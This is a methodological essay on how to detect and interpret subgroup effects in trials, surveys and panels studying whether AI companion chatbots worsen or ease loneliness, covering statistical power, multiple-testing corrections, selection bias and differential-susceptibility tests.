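The most worrying kind of interaction, in which a chatbot helps one half of the sample and harms the other, is easier to detect. The two effects must then differ by more than twice the average effect, which makes up for the interaction's standard error being twice that of the average effect. If the chatbot lowered loneliness by 0.1 SD in one half and raised it by 0.1 SD in the other, the interaction would be 0.2 SD and 3,100 people would be enough. A trial of ordinary size may therefore detect a reversal between two large groups even though it can't detect that one benefits somewhat more than the other.

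Vulnerable groups are seldom half the sample, and the standard error of the interaction grows quickly as the trait becomes rarer. If a share p of participants get the chatbot and a share q have the trait, the standard error is σ/√(N × p(1−p) × q(1−q)).

| Share of sample with the trait | Smallest detectable interaction with 8,000 people | People needed to detect 0.1 SD |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.13 SD | 12,500 |
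| 20% | 0.16 SD | 19,600 |
| 10% | 0.21 SD | 34,800 |
| 5% | 0.29 SD | 66,000 |
| 2% | 0.45 SD | 160,000 |

These figures assume arms of equal size and no adjustment for starting scores. If starting and final loneliness correlate at 0.7, adjusting for starting loneliness shrinks the unexplained spread by about 29%, and the smallest detectable interaction for an evenly split trait falls from 0.125 to 0.09 SD. Recruiting more people from the rare group also helps, provided the researcher reweights the sample before estimating an average for the whole population.

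A small trial can still produce a significant interaction by chance, but the estimate will then be too large. With 8,000 people and an evenly split trait, an estimated interaction must be at least 0.088 SD to be significant. If the true interaction is 0.05 SD, every significant estimate in the right direction overstates it by at least 75%.

### Testing many traits at once

An investigator who tests 20 traits that make no difference should expect one of them to look significant at the 5% level. Testing several outcomes multiplies the number of tests, so five traits and five outcomes make 25. If those tests were independent and no trait made a difference, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 72%.

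The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 25 tests and a threshold of 0.05, each p-value has to be below 0.002. This is stricter than necessary when outcomes overlap, as loneliness and depression do. The Romano–Wolf procedure allows for the overlap by resampling the data many times to estimate how extreme the largest result would be by chance alone. Both methods limit the risk of making even one false claim.

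The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure allows some false claims but limits their expected proportion among the claims accepted. The researcher ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 2 × 0.05/m and so on, where m is the number of tests, and accepts every result up to and including the last one that falls under its threshold. If many traits matter, the later thresholds are fairly lenient, but if only one does, its threshold is the same as under Bonferroni.

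Testing fewer traits limits false positives with the least loss of statistical power, because every correction for multiple tests makes real interactions harder to detect. An investigator who names three moderators in advance loses much less power than one who tests thirty and corrects for them afterwards.

### The French trial of daily personal conversations

Fréget, Reshef and Senik had a sample large enough to look for interactions of moderate size. They planned for 10,000 adults from a French online panel and, according to Osmonbekov, ended up with 12,365. They asked a randomly chosen half to talk briefly about their experiences, feelings, goals or worries with an AI tool of their choice at least once a day for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. The researchers never saw the conversations, and participants kept their own count of the days they had one.

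The control group, which carried on as usual, could still use AI. The trial's registry entry, Fréget, Reshef and Senik's *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), shows that the researchers asked this group to note any days on which they discussed personal matters with a chatbot. The trial therefore compares more personal AI use with less, and estimates the effect of being asked to talk to a chatbot. As in the abstention trial, the effect of actually talking to one is probably larger.

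In their plan, Fréget and colleagues didn't predict whether the conversations would help or harm people. They wrote that these could help through support and a chance to put worries into words, or harm through rumination. They thought AI might equally encourage people to see friends or replace those friends.

The average results all pointed to harm. Fréget and colleagues report in their working paper's abstract that people in the chatbot group became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed than the control group, and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov adds that they spent less time in person with friends and family, even though they rated the conversations as enjoyable. Fréget told Osmonbekov that a conversation with AI might prolong rumination or reinforce a grievance, and leave someone less inclined to go out or ring a friend. This explanation is a guess, since nobody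 read the conversations.

Neither the abstract nor Osmonbekov's article gives an effect size, so we can't tell from them how large the harm was. In a trial with 12,365 people, an estimated effect of 0.035 SD is enough for statistical significance, and adjusting for starting scores lowers that threshold further. On a loneliness scale with an SD of 2 points, 0.035 SD is 0.07 points. The abstract's phrase "consistently adverse" could therefore describe anything from a trivial effect to a serious one. The consistency is also weaker evidence than five or six separate confirmations would be, because people who feel lonelier also tend to report less satisfaction and more depression.

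The abstract and the article are silent on subgroups too, though the analysis plan named five moderators in advance:

- loneliness at the start, split at a UCLA score of 5
- how often the person worked from home
- gender
- age, in five bands from 18–24 to 55 and over
- being single or in a couple

If everyone completed the final survey, the trial could detect a difference of about 0.10 SD between the lonelier and less lonely halves of the sample. A group that makes up a tenth of the sample, as the youngest age band might, would have to differ from everyone else by about 0.17 SD. If the average harm was about 0.05 SD, a difference of 0.10 SD between the halves would mean no harm in one and 0.10 SD in the other. The trial would probably miss a smaller difference, so a non-significant result on these five traits would not show that lonely and sociable people respond alike.

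Splitting loneliness scores at 5 also weakens the test, because it groups someone who scores 5 with someone who scores 9 but not with someone who scores 4. When a trait has a bell-shaped distribution, splitting it at the median loses about as much information as dropping 36% of the participants. The loss here may differ because the scores run only from 3 to 9, but using the full score would be better.

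The plan has five moderators and five main measures of well-being, which implies at least 25 tests, as in the earlier example. Fréget and colleagues use the Romano–Wolf procedure to correct for testing multiple outcomes within each of three families, such as well-being and social contact. They don't mention any correction across moderators in the plan, so a single significant interaction from this trial would deserve some suspicion.

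### The British trial of warmer and colder models

Everyone in Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial talked to an AI, and the researchers varied what kind of AI it was. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers that they added to the internal activations of Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta. Adding more of the vector made the model behave more like someone seeking a relationship. It joked, claimed feelings and experiences of its own, and showed an interest in the user. Subtracting the vector made it cold and formal. The vector kept working when a user asked the model to behave differently, unlike an instruction in a prompt.

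The researchers created five versions, from coldest to warmest, and assigned about 400 people to each. They also randomised whether participants discussed emotional topics or British policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Participants talked for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of the 2,028 people who signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 finished. There was no sign that any condition lost more people than the others.

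On average, people found the two warmer versions more engaging than the two colder ones, by 7.4 points out of 100. That advantage shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth, as the warm models lost some of their appeal and the cold ones gained some. The gap in attachment, however, widened over the month. Users of the warmer versions felt 6.0 points sadder than users of the colder ones when the week's conversations ended. Most of these effects peaked at the moderately warm version rather than the warmest, which suggests that users can find a model too friendly.

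Warmer models changed emotional health by 0.00 SD (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and social health, which covers loneliness and social contact, by 0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10). Discussing emotional topics worsened emotional health by 0.06 SD relative to discussing policy. The intervals for warmth rule out a large average effect over a month, but warmth could still have helped some people and harmed others.

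In the first version of their paper, Kirk and colleagues looked for such differences in two ways. Their list of traits included age, gender, education, income, disability, religion, emotional and social health at the start, how often people used AI, and whether they liked the idea of a humanlike assistant. For the first analysis, the researchers fitted an equation with the traits and a marker for what they called the companionship condition, meaning a warmer model together with emotional topics. It had no interaction term. They found 34 associations between traits and outcomes, of which 33 survived a correction across all combinations. (The 34 had probably already passed an earlier correction within each outcome.)

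Without an interaction term, the equation can only identify predictors of outcome. In the notation above, the 33 associations estimate c and not d, so a developer can't use them to decide whom to protect from warm models.

Outcomes that concern the AI itself, such as sadness when the conversations end, are a partial exception. Nobody can miss an AI they never spoke to, so a trait that predicts this sadness arguably does identify people who become attached to chatbots, whether warm or cold. But it may also identify people who give high ratings on every questionnaire, and the trial has no group without AI that could distinguish the two. The exception doesn't apply to loneliness or depression, because people can experience either with or without a chatbot.

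The second analysis did include interactions between each trait and the companionship condition. None of the 104 interactions remained significant after correction, but the test was too weak to show that vulnerable people respond to companionship features the same way as everyone else.

Only two of the five model versions counted as warm, and only half the participants discussed emotional topics, so about a fifth of the sample was in the companionship condition. With 1,820 people and a trait that splits them evenly, the smallest detectable interaction is about 0.33 SD. With equal arms, it would have been 0.26 SD. Correcting for the 104 interactions tested raises the 0.33 SD minimum. If only one interaction were real, it would need a p-value below 0.0005 to pass the correction, and it would have to be about 0.5 SD to have an 80% chance of passing.

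Suppose half the sample is lonely, and the companionship condition raises attachment by 0.35 SD in lonely people and 0.05 SD in everyone else. Most people would call that difference important, but under these assumptions a single uncorrected test would detect it about 73% of the time, and the corrected test only about 18% of the time. For a trait that one person in ten has, the smallest interaction detectable before correction is 0.55 SD.

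The true figures are probably somewhat better than these. Kirk and colleagues measured attachment every week, which averages out some noise, and they could adjust emotional and social health for each person's starting score. With a correlation of 0.7 between starting and final health, 0.33 SD would become 0.23 SD, still about four times the largest average effect on health in the trial. The null result is decent evidence against very large differences between common groups, such as men and women, but hardly any evidence about small groups of very vulnerable people.

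The 104 tests also compared warm, emotional conversations with other conversations with AI, so they were not designed to detect whether daily chatbot use of any kind harms lonely people.

### When to believe a subgroup claim

Medical researchers have had the same trouble with subgroups for decades, and they have written checklists for it. Stefan Schandelmaier and colleagues published ICEMAN, an instrument for judging the credibility of claimed moderators, in 2020. For a randomised trial it has five core questions:

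1. Did the researchers correctly predict the direction of the difference before the trial?
2. Does earlier evidence support it?
3. Does a test of interaction make chance an unlikely explanation?
4. Did the researchers test only a few traits, or allow for the number they tested?
5. If the trait is a matter of degree, did they avoid arbitrary cut-offs?

ICEMAN's third question is stricter than the usual 5% rule. It treats chance as a likely explanation for an interaction with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05, and reserves its best rating for p-values of 0.005 or less. Zhao and colleagues' finding that stopping AI use helped long-standing account holders more had a p-value of 0.021. By this standard, the finding is worth testing in another trial but is a poor basis for treating long-standing and new account holders differently.

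The French trial would do well on the fourth question because it tests only five moderators, all chosen in advance. It would do worse on two others, because the plan doesn't include a prediction of which groups would fare worse, and it divides participants into more and less lonely groups at the median of a pilot sample. If Fréget and colleagues find that lonely people suffered more, a sceptic could fairly object that they would have reported the opposite result with the same confidence. The researchers could partly answer that objection by repeating the test with the full loneliness score.

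The PATH statement, which David Kent and colleagues also published in 2020, recommends an alternative to testing traits one at a time. The researcher first combines many traits into a single prediction of how badly each person is likely to do, using a model that leaves out who got the treatment. The researcher then groups people by that prediction and estimates the treatment's effect in each group, in both absolute and relative terms. In a chatbot trial, the prediction might be how lonely a person will be in a month, given their age, living situation and loneliness at the start.

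Sorting people by their predicted outcome replaces dozens of weak interaction tests with one stronger test. It suits a trial like the French one, which has a control group and a clear average effect. But it can only find differences in effect that follow the predicted outcome. In medicine they often do, because patients at high risk of a heart attack have more to gain from preventing one. Nobody knows yet whether they do for companion-style use. Two people with the same predicted loneliness could respond in opposite ways, perhaps because one tends to ruminate and the other doesn't, and this method would put both in the same band.

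## Reading surveys and long-term panels of existing users

The trials so far have lasted a month at most, and few of their participants were looking for a companion. Surveys reach people the trials miss, who are using products they chose themselves. For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 adult users of Character.AI, half of whom had used it for over a year.

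But people were not randomly assigned to become users, so survey results have the same weakness as the link Fang and colleagues found between longer chats and loneliness.

### How selection can invent a vulnerable group

Lonely people may be more likely to start using companions, and this selection can make users look lonelier than non-users, as in the six-user example. It can also create the false impression that the chatbot harms only isolated people.

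Suppose a chatbot has no effect on anyone. There are 1,000 isolated people and 1,000 well-connected people, and half of each group has recently lost someone through a death or a break-up. Isolated people with a loss have few friends to call, so 40% of them use the chatbot. Everyone else has a 10% chance of using it.

| | Users | Loneliness | Non-users | Loneliness | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
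| Isolated, recent loss | 200 | 8.0 | 300 | 8.0 | 0 |
| Isolated, no loss | 50 | 6.0 | 450 | 6.0 | 0 |
| All isolated people | 250 | 7.6 | 750 | 6.8 | +0.8 |
| Connected, recent loss | 50 | 5.0 | 450 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Connected, no loss | 50 | 4.0 | 450 | 4.0 | 0 |
| All connected people | 100 | 4.5 | 900 | 4.5 | 0 |

A researcher who asked about isolation but not about losses would find that users were 0.8 points lonelier than non-users among isolated people, with no gap among connected people. Using the interaction test from the previous section, the researcher would wrongly conclude that isolation is a moderator. A larger survey would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

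Loneliness and chatbot use can also increase each other. Researchers call it reverse causation when the outcome, such as loneliness, causes the use. A single survey can't show which came first, or whether having few friends led someone to use a chatbot or resulted from using one.

A survey of current users also leaves out everyone who has quit. Suppose 100 people start using a companion, which harms 30 and helps 70. If 20 of the harmed people quit, a later survey would find harm in 10 of the remaining 80 users, or 12.5%. If instead 40 of the people it helped quit because they have made friends, the survey would find harm in 30 of 60, or 50%. The survey can therefore understate or overstate the rate of harm, and readers can't tell which from the survey alone.

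### A survey of Character.AI users

Zhang and colleagues recruited Americans who had used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three of its characters, so people who quit within weeks were ineligible. Participants rated their well-being on six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, support and belonging.

Only 11.8% of the users named companionship as their main purpose, but 51.0% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner". Of the 237 people who also donated chat logs, 92.9% had at least one companionship conversation. The supplement to the published paper, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), shows that users were more likely to donate their logs if they had lower well-being, used chatbots less intensively and disclosed more to them.

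People with fewer close friends and relatives were slightly more likely to use the app mainly for companionship, by about 3 percentage points for each standard deviation. They were also more willing to disclose personal matters to chatbots. Both findings are consistent with a selection effect, in which people who already have fewer close ties turn to chatbots for companionship.

Companionship users also reported lower well-being, by 0.48 points in a model that adjusts for how intensively people used chatbots but not for the size of their social network. In another model, which adjusts for network size but not intensity, the gap is 0.22 points, with a 95% confidence interval that only just excludes zero. (The paper labels its coefficients as standardised, but the intercepts imply that well-being stayed on its seven-point scale.) Everyone surveyed used Character.AI, so both models compare companionship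 users with other users of the app, who came mainly for fun, information or curiosity.

The gap was wider among people who disclosed more and among those who used chatbots more intensively, but only when the researchers classified people by their stated main purpose, which put about 133 people in the companionship group. Neither interaction was significant when the researchers classified people by how they described their chatbot. Disclosure is also linked to existing distress, because people can only confide troubles they already have. Of the high-disclosure conversations, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts.

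Zhang and colleagues found no significant interaction between companionship use and network size. For each SD fewer close ties, the companionship gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.28 points wider to 0.14 points narrower. They also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether an interaction is too small to matter, and concluded that this one fell within limits of ±0.10. Their confidence interval doesn't fit inside those limits, but the figures agree if the researchers first converted every variable to SD units. If so, ±0.10 would be roughly ±0.4 points of well-being per SD of network size, because so few people counted as companionship users, and the test ruled out only very large differences between isolated and connected users.

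More intensive use was associated with higher well-being, and more strongly among people with small social networks (0.36 points per unit of intensity at one SD below the average network size, against 0.14 at one SD above). The researchers interpret this as heavy use eroding the benefits of having friends, but the same result fits the idea that heavy use helps isolated people most. It may reflect neither, since the intensity scale includes an item about being proud to tell people about one's chatbots, which contented users are more likely to endorse.

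Press coverage claimed more than the data supported. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) states that intense use among people with smaller networks was correlated with poor well-being. People with smaller networks did report lower well-being overall, but the heavier users among them reported higher well-being than the lighter users. A second version, Stanford University's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users*, adds that users with limited networks felt lonelier after seeking support from chatbots. The researchers surveyed each person only once, so they could not tell whether anyone had become lonelier.

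Other surveys suggest the opposite. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* found that companionship use was associated with lower loneliness among older people in Guangzhou, but it has the same difficulty separating cause from effect.

### Why a type of user is not a group with a known effect

*The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) surveyed 404 people who had used companion chatbots weekly for at least a month, and sorted them into types instead of testing one trait at a time. Longer sessions correlated weakly with loneliness (r = 0.10), but the correlation was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for personality, network size and other traits. The study's model explained half the variation in loneliness, mostly because neurotic people and people with few friends are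 lonelier.

Liu and colleagues then used k-means clustering, an algorithm that groups people with similar answers, and settled on seven types. "Fulfilled Dependent Users" (18% of the sample) had long sessions, high scores for problematic use and below-average loneliness. "Lonely Moderate Users" (14%) scored similarly high for problematic use but were very lonely. The researchers conclude that similar patterns of use can lead to markedly different outcomes depending on the person.

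The survey can't support the causal claim in "lead to". Loneliness was one of the characteristics that defined the types, so some types were bound to be lonelier than others. Nobody knows how lonely the users would have been without a chatbot. The Lonely Moderate Users might have been even lonelier, and the Fulfilled Dependent Users might have had an even better social life.

The types also overlap. A silhouette score compares how close people are to their own cluster and to the nearest other one, where 1 means clear separation and 0 means people are on the border. The average here was −0.04, so a typical participant was about as close to another type as to their own. If a developer gave each type a different chatbot, many people would be assigned one based on a label that a slightly different analysis would have changed.

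### Comparing people and comparing a person with their own average

Surveying the same people repeatedly allows a different comparison. In this invented example, two people each report three times how many days a week they use a companion and how lonely they are.

| | Days of use | Loneliness | Average use | Average loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gita | 1, 2, 3 | 5, 4, 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Hugo | 5, 6, 7 | 8, 7, 6 | 6 | 7 |

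Hugo uses the companion more than Gita and is lonelier. This between-person association is 0.75 points of extra loneliness per extra day of use. But each of them is less lonely than usual when they use it more than usual. This within-person association has the opposite sign, with loneliness falling by 1 point per extra day of use.

To find the within-person association, a researcher subtracts each person's own average from their scores and then checks whether people are lonelier than usual when they use companion AI more than usual. The subtraction removes the influence of anything about a person that stays constant and has a constant effect, such as temperament or upbringing, even if nobody measured it. Interpreting a between-person association as an effect requires assuming that the researcher measured and adjusted for every important difference between users and non-users. The within-person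 comparison rests on a weaker assumption, which still fails if something else that changes over time, such as a break-up, drives both use and loneliness.

Within-person analysis also can't measure the effect of use on people whose use never changes, and these may include the most committed users. It doesn't show the direction of cause either. If Gita used the companion more because she was already feeling better, her numbers would look the same as if the companion had made her feel better.

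To find out whether use affects loneliness or loneliness affects use, researchers often test whether use at one survey predicts loneliness at the next, adjusting for earlier loneliness, and then test the reverse. The simplest version of this method only partly removes stable differences between people, because one loneliness score is a noisy measure of how lonely someone generally is. When a chronically lonely user is compared with a sociable non-user, the user's later loneliness can therefore look like a consequence of use.

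### Panels that follow users for a year

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia every four months for a year. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys. At each survey, 26% to 30% reported using chatbots for social purposes, which included asking for advice on life decisions.

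People who felt more emotionally isolated went on to use chatbots more, and people who increased their use went on to feel more isolated. Folk told 404 Media that both associations were small and about the same size. With a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more use, but use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

The panel therefore gives better evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots than that chatbots make people lonelier, because the first effect appeared with both measures and the second only with the single-question measure. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains the mismatch by saying that social connection is more stable and therefore harder to shift. That is plausible, but so is chance, and Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

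Folk also warned against calling the pattern a "spiral", since other changes in people's lives could make them both lonelier and more inclined to use chatbots. The researchers could check some of these changes. Hedrih reports that a break-up tended to precede a fall in social connection but not a rise in chatbot use, which makes break-ups a less likely explanation. But the surveys were four months apart, so they could miss someone who started using a chatbot after a break-up and stopped a few weeks later.

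A second panel, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), followed heavier users. It surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. The first round used the same recruitment rules as the team's earlier survey and drew a very similar sample, so the two surveys may share many participants and may not be independent evidence.

The subtitle states that sustained AI companionship "predicts lower well-being through lower human interaction", but the evidence is weaker than this wording suggests. Use at the first survey had no significant direct association with well-being a year later (for intensity of use, β = −0.03, p = 0.51). The significant links involve use at the second survey. People who used chatbots more intensively at that point also spent less time with others in person (β = −0.17), and people who spent less time with others reported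 lower well-being. Multiplied together, these links give about 0.02 SD lower well-being per SD of use.

Zhang and colleagues measured in-person contact only at the second survey, alongside later use and well-being, so the order of events is unknown. Someone who moved to a new city in the eighth month might see fewer people, feel worse and chat more because of the move, and their answers would still fit the proposed pathway. When the team replaced later use with a blend of earlier and later use, the association stayed negative but shrank as earlier use got more weight. It would be expected to shrink this way if part of it came from events around the time of the second survey.

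Unlike most surveys of users, this panel includes people who quit. By the second survey, 108 of the 439 participants had stopped, and the researchers counted their use as zero. Heavier users at the start were more likely to continue. Repeating the analysis without the quitters gave similar results.

Dropout was the bigger problem, at 63%, largely because people had left the recruitment platform. Average life satisfaction fell from 4.99 to 4.41 between the surveys, but this may partly reflect who returned, since people with lower well-being at the start were more likely to come back. The researchers adjusted for the estimated chance of returning, but that can't fully replace the missing answers.

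### Replika users on Reddit

In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Reddit posts instead of questionnaires. They found users who had written phrases such as "my Replika" and took each person's first post on a Replika forum as the start of use. They collected all of that person's Reddit posts from the year before and the year after, and used software to estimate how many showed signs of loneliness, depression or suicidal thinking.

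The researchers compared Replika users with people who posted on forums about chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who posted about voice assistants, and people who posted about films or cute animals. The last group had no date of first use, so the researchers gave each person in it a placebo date. They then matched people on their earlier posting habits, vocabulary and signs of distress, which left 1,984 Replika users.

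The final step, difference-in-differences, subtracts the comparison group's change from the Replika group's change. If loneliness language rose from 2% to 3% of posts among Replika users and from 1% to 1.5% in the comparison group, the estimate would be 0.5 percentage points. The method removes fixed differences between the groups, but it assumes that both would have changed by the same amount without Replika (parallel trends). Yuan and colleagues report that trends before the start date supported this assumption.

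Signs of loneliness and suicidal thinking rose among Replika users relative to all three comparison groups. But signs of loneliness hardly changed in the Replika users' own posts (a mean difference of 0.03), and most of the gap came from falls of 0.30 to 0.47 in the comparison groups. Matching might have caused those falls, because a film fan chosen for sounding as lonely as a Replika user may have been having an unusually bad year and then recovered. Signs of suicidal thinking did rise among the Replika users themselves, so matching can't explain all of that result.

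The start date is also a problem because it marks a person's first post on a Replika forum, which may come well after their first conversation with Replika. People may join a forum when something goes wrong. In February 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play, which upset many users and probably prompted some to post for the first time. Nobody in the Replika group had posted on those forums before their start date. If the analysis counted posts on those forums, where loneliness is a normal topic, loneliness language could rise without anyone becoming lonelier.

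### Checks for a reader

A reader can first check who was eligible and when the researchers measured each trait. If participants had to be current users, the results don't cover people who had already quit. If the researchers measured network size or disclosure only after months of use, the study doesn't show that either one is a moderator.

A negative control is a comparison that should show no effect, so any association indicates bias. One example is loneliness in the year before someone first tried a companion. The chatbot can't have caused that loneliness, so if future users were already lonelier than other people, the difference reflects selection. A researcher can also use a different activity as the control. If people who watch television alone late at night are as lonely as people who chat to a companion late at night, the companion may not be the cause.

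Sensitivity analysis estimates how strong an unmeasured cause would have to be to explain the whole result. In the simplest case, the false gap equals how much more common the cause is among users than non-users, multiplied by how much it changes the outcome. In the invented example, 80% of isolated users had a recent loss, against 40% of isolated non-users, and a loss added 2 points of loneliness, so the false gap is (0.8 − 0.4) × 2 = 0.8 points.

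The same calculation applies to the Character.AI survey. A hidden cause could explain the 0.48-point gap in well-being if it were 40 percentage points more common among companionship users and lowered well-being by 1.2 points. That is a demanding requirement, since being single was associated with well-being only about 0.47 points lower. A much weaker hidden cause could explain the 0.22-point gap, such as one that is 20 percentage points more common and lowers well-being by 1.1 points. Depression could plausibly be such a cause, because the survey questions are directly about feeling bad and feeling lonely.

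Anyone claiming that isolated users fare worse needs to do this calculation separately for isolated and connected people, because a hidden cause may affect who uses the chatbot in only one group. In the invented example, the gap among connected people was zero, which a reader could easily have taken as proof that selection wasn't a problem.

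## Telling general sensitivity from vulnerability to harm

If a trial showed that a chatbot harmed lonely people more than others, its developer could explain the result in two ways. Lonely people might be more easily hurt by a bad chatbot but benefit no more than others from a good one, in which case the developer should mainly protect them. Or they might respond more strongly to any chatbot, in which case a better one would help them more than it helped others. Developmental psychologists have long argued over the same question about children and their upbringing.

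### Three hypotheses about sensitive people

The oldest hypothesis, diathesis-stress, is that some people have a weakness (a diathesis) that shows only under stress, so they do worse than others in a bad environment and about as well in a good one. The reverse hypothesis, vantage sensitivity, is that some people gain more than others from a good environment but are hurt no more by a bad one. In 2009, Jay Belsky and Michael Pluess argued for differential susceptibility, the hypothesis that the same people are more affected than others by both good and bad environments.

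Children with difficult temperaments are the best-known example. Meike Slagt and colleagues pooled 84 studies in 2016 and found that these children suffered more from harsh parenting than easy-going children did, but also gained more from good parenting.

In this invented example, people spend a month with a harmful, neutral or supportive companion. The figures are their well-being afterwards, in standard deviations above or below the average.

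| | Harmful | Neutral | Supportive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most users | −0.1 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Sensitive users under diathesis-stress | −0.5 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Sensitive users under vantage sensitivity | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Sensitive users under differential susceptibility | −0.3 | 0.0 | +0.3 |

On a graph of well-being against the quality of the companion, each row is a line. Under diathesis-stress, the sensitive users' line starts far below the line for most users and meets it at the supportive end. Under vantage sensitivity, the two lines start together at the harmful end and move apart toward the supportive end. Under differential susceptibility, they cross in the middle.

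Under all three hypotheses, sensitive users gain 0.3 SD per step and most users gain 0.1 SD. The interaction is 0.2 under each, so investigators can't use a significant interaction to identify the right hypothesis. They can identify it only from where the two groups' lines meet.

### A looser use of the word in media research

Patti Valkenburg and Jochen Peter brought the idea to media research in 2013 with their Differential Susceptibility to Media Effects Model. They sorted the traits that make people susceptible into three kinds: dispositional (such as temperament), developmental (such as age) and social (such as family and friends). These traits affect someone's thoughts, emotions and bodily arousal during media use, and those responses lead to any lasting effects.

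Valkenburg and Peter proposed that each trait can influence both how much people use a medium and how it affects them. Having few friends, for instance, might lead someone to use an AI companion and also change its effect. They also expected these effects to influence later use. Their model therefore predicts the selection and reverse causation that make surveys of chatbot users hard to interpret.

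"Susceptibility" has a weaker meaning in the media model than it does for Belsky and Pluess. A trait counts if it changes the effect at all, even if it only makes people easier to harm. A study that cites the model and finds a moderator has not shown that anyone is sensitive in both directions.

### Three tests and their weaknesses

All three common tests start from the interaction equation. Let E be the quality of the companion (−1 for harmful, 0 for neutral, +1 for supportive) and let S be 1 for sensitive users and 0 for everyone else:

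well-being = a + bE + cS + dES + e

The two groups' lines cross where E = −c/d. In the diathesis-stress row, c is −0.2 and d is 0.2, so the lines cross at +1, the supportive end. In the differential susceptibility row, c is zero, so they cross at 0.

In 2012, Keith Widaman and colleagues rewrote the regression equation so that software estimates the crossover point directly, with a confidence interval. If the whole interval lies well inside the range of companions studied, the result favours differential susceptibility. If the interval includes the supportive end, diathesis-stress is still possible. The estimate can be imprecise because it divides one noisy number by another. With 1,600 people spread evenly over the three companions, half of them sensitive, the interval in the differential susceptibility case would run from about −0.5 to +0.5. With 400 people, it would cover nearly the whole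 range from harmful to supportive.

A regions-of-significance analysis identifies the companions for which the two groups differ significantly. Differential susceptibility requires a significant difference at both ends of the range, with the sensitive group worse off at one end and better off at the other. The result depends heavily on sample size. With 1,600 people, the groups in the example should differ significantly below −0.6 and above +0.6. With 400, they would typically not differ significantly anywhere. If the true crossing is off-centre, a mid-sized study may be too small to detect the region at one end, which would lead the investigator to report diathesis-stress instead.

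The lines enclose a triangle on each side of the crossing. In 2012, Glenn Roisman and colleagues proposed calculating the **proportion of the interaction**, which is the area of the triangle on the good side divided by the total area of both. A result near 0 suggests diathesis-stress, near 1 vantage sensitivity and near 0.5 differential susceptibility. Many researchers require a value between 0.40 and 0.60 to conclude differential susceptibility. In the example, the lines must therefore cross in the middle tenth of the range. Even with 1,600 people and perfectly symmetrical true effects, a study would pass that test only about 30% of the time. Marco Del Giudice exposed this problem in simulations in 2017 and suggested accepting 0.20 to 0.80, which raises the pass rate in the example to nearly 80%.

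The range of environments studied can also determine which pattern researchers find. If they left out the supportive companion, the differential susceptibility row would look like diathesis-stress, with lines that meet at neutral and separate at the harmful end. If they left out the harmful companion, it would look like vantage sensitivity. The outcome scale can have the same effect. A questionnaire that only counts symptoms can't distinguish someone who is doing well from someone who just has no symptoms, so it may miss the benefits of a good companion.

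### Why comparing use with non-use can't settle it

A trial that assigns people to either a harmful chatbot or no chatbot can't distinguish diathesis-stress from differential susceptibility, because both predict that sensitive users will do worse than others with a harmful chatbot. The two differ only in their predictions for supportive companions, which the trial doesn't test.

Going without a chatbot can't stand in for a missing point on the scale from harmful to supportive, because it has no fixed place on that scale. It may mean an evening alone for an isolated person and dinner with friends for a sociable one. Compared with going without it, the same chatbot could therefore help the first person and harm the second, even if both would feel the same after using it.

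A study could separate the hypotheses by randomly assigning people to at least three versions of a companion. One might flatter users and discourage them from leaving, one might answer plainly, and one might be supportive and encourage them to see friends. An ethics committee would rightly refuse to let researchers give people at risk a companion built to hurt them. Researchers could instead use mild versions for short periods, or recruit people who already use a poor product and randomly move some of them to a better one. Both options narrow the range of companion quality, which makes the crossing harder to find.

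Chatbots also adapt to the person typing. A version designed to be supportive may behave worse with someone in distress, so sensitive users may not get the same treatment as everyone else using that version. Researchers would need to rate the conversations themselves to find out whether this happens.

The British trial varied the companion's warmth over five levels, and Kirk and colleagues found no trait that significantly changed the effect. But a warm companion can be supportive or harmful.

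### When the effect changes sign

Suppose a chatbot changes a person's loneliness by 0.05 + 0.10x standard deviations (SD), where x is how many SD above average their loneliness was at the start. A person of average loneliness becomes 0.05 SD lonelier. Someone 2 SD above average becomes 0.25 SD lonelier, and someone 2 SD below average becomes 0.15 SD less lonely. The effect is zero at x = −0.5. If starting loneliness is normally distributed, about 69% of people are above that point and are predicted to become lonelier.

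The 69% figure isn't the share of people harmed, because people who start equally lonely can still respond differently. It also depends on how loneliness scores are distributed. On the three-item UCLA scale, with a mean of 5.5 and an SD of 1.7, the crossing falls at about 4.7, so the predicted harm applies to everyone who scores 5 or more. Because the scale has only seven possible scores, the share of people in that group may be far from 69%.

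The crossing, where the effect changes from benefit to harm, is uncertain too. If a trial of 8,000 people produced exactly these coefficient estimates, the 95% confidence interval for the crossing would run from about −1.2 to −0.1, so the share of people on the harmful side could be anywhere from 52% to 88%. These limits also mark the regions of significance. The trial would show significant harm for the loneliest 52% of people and significant benefit for the least lonely 12%, and the sign of the effect would be unclear for the other 36%.

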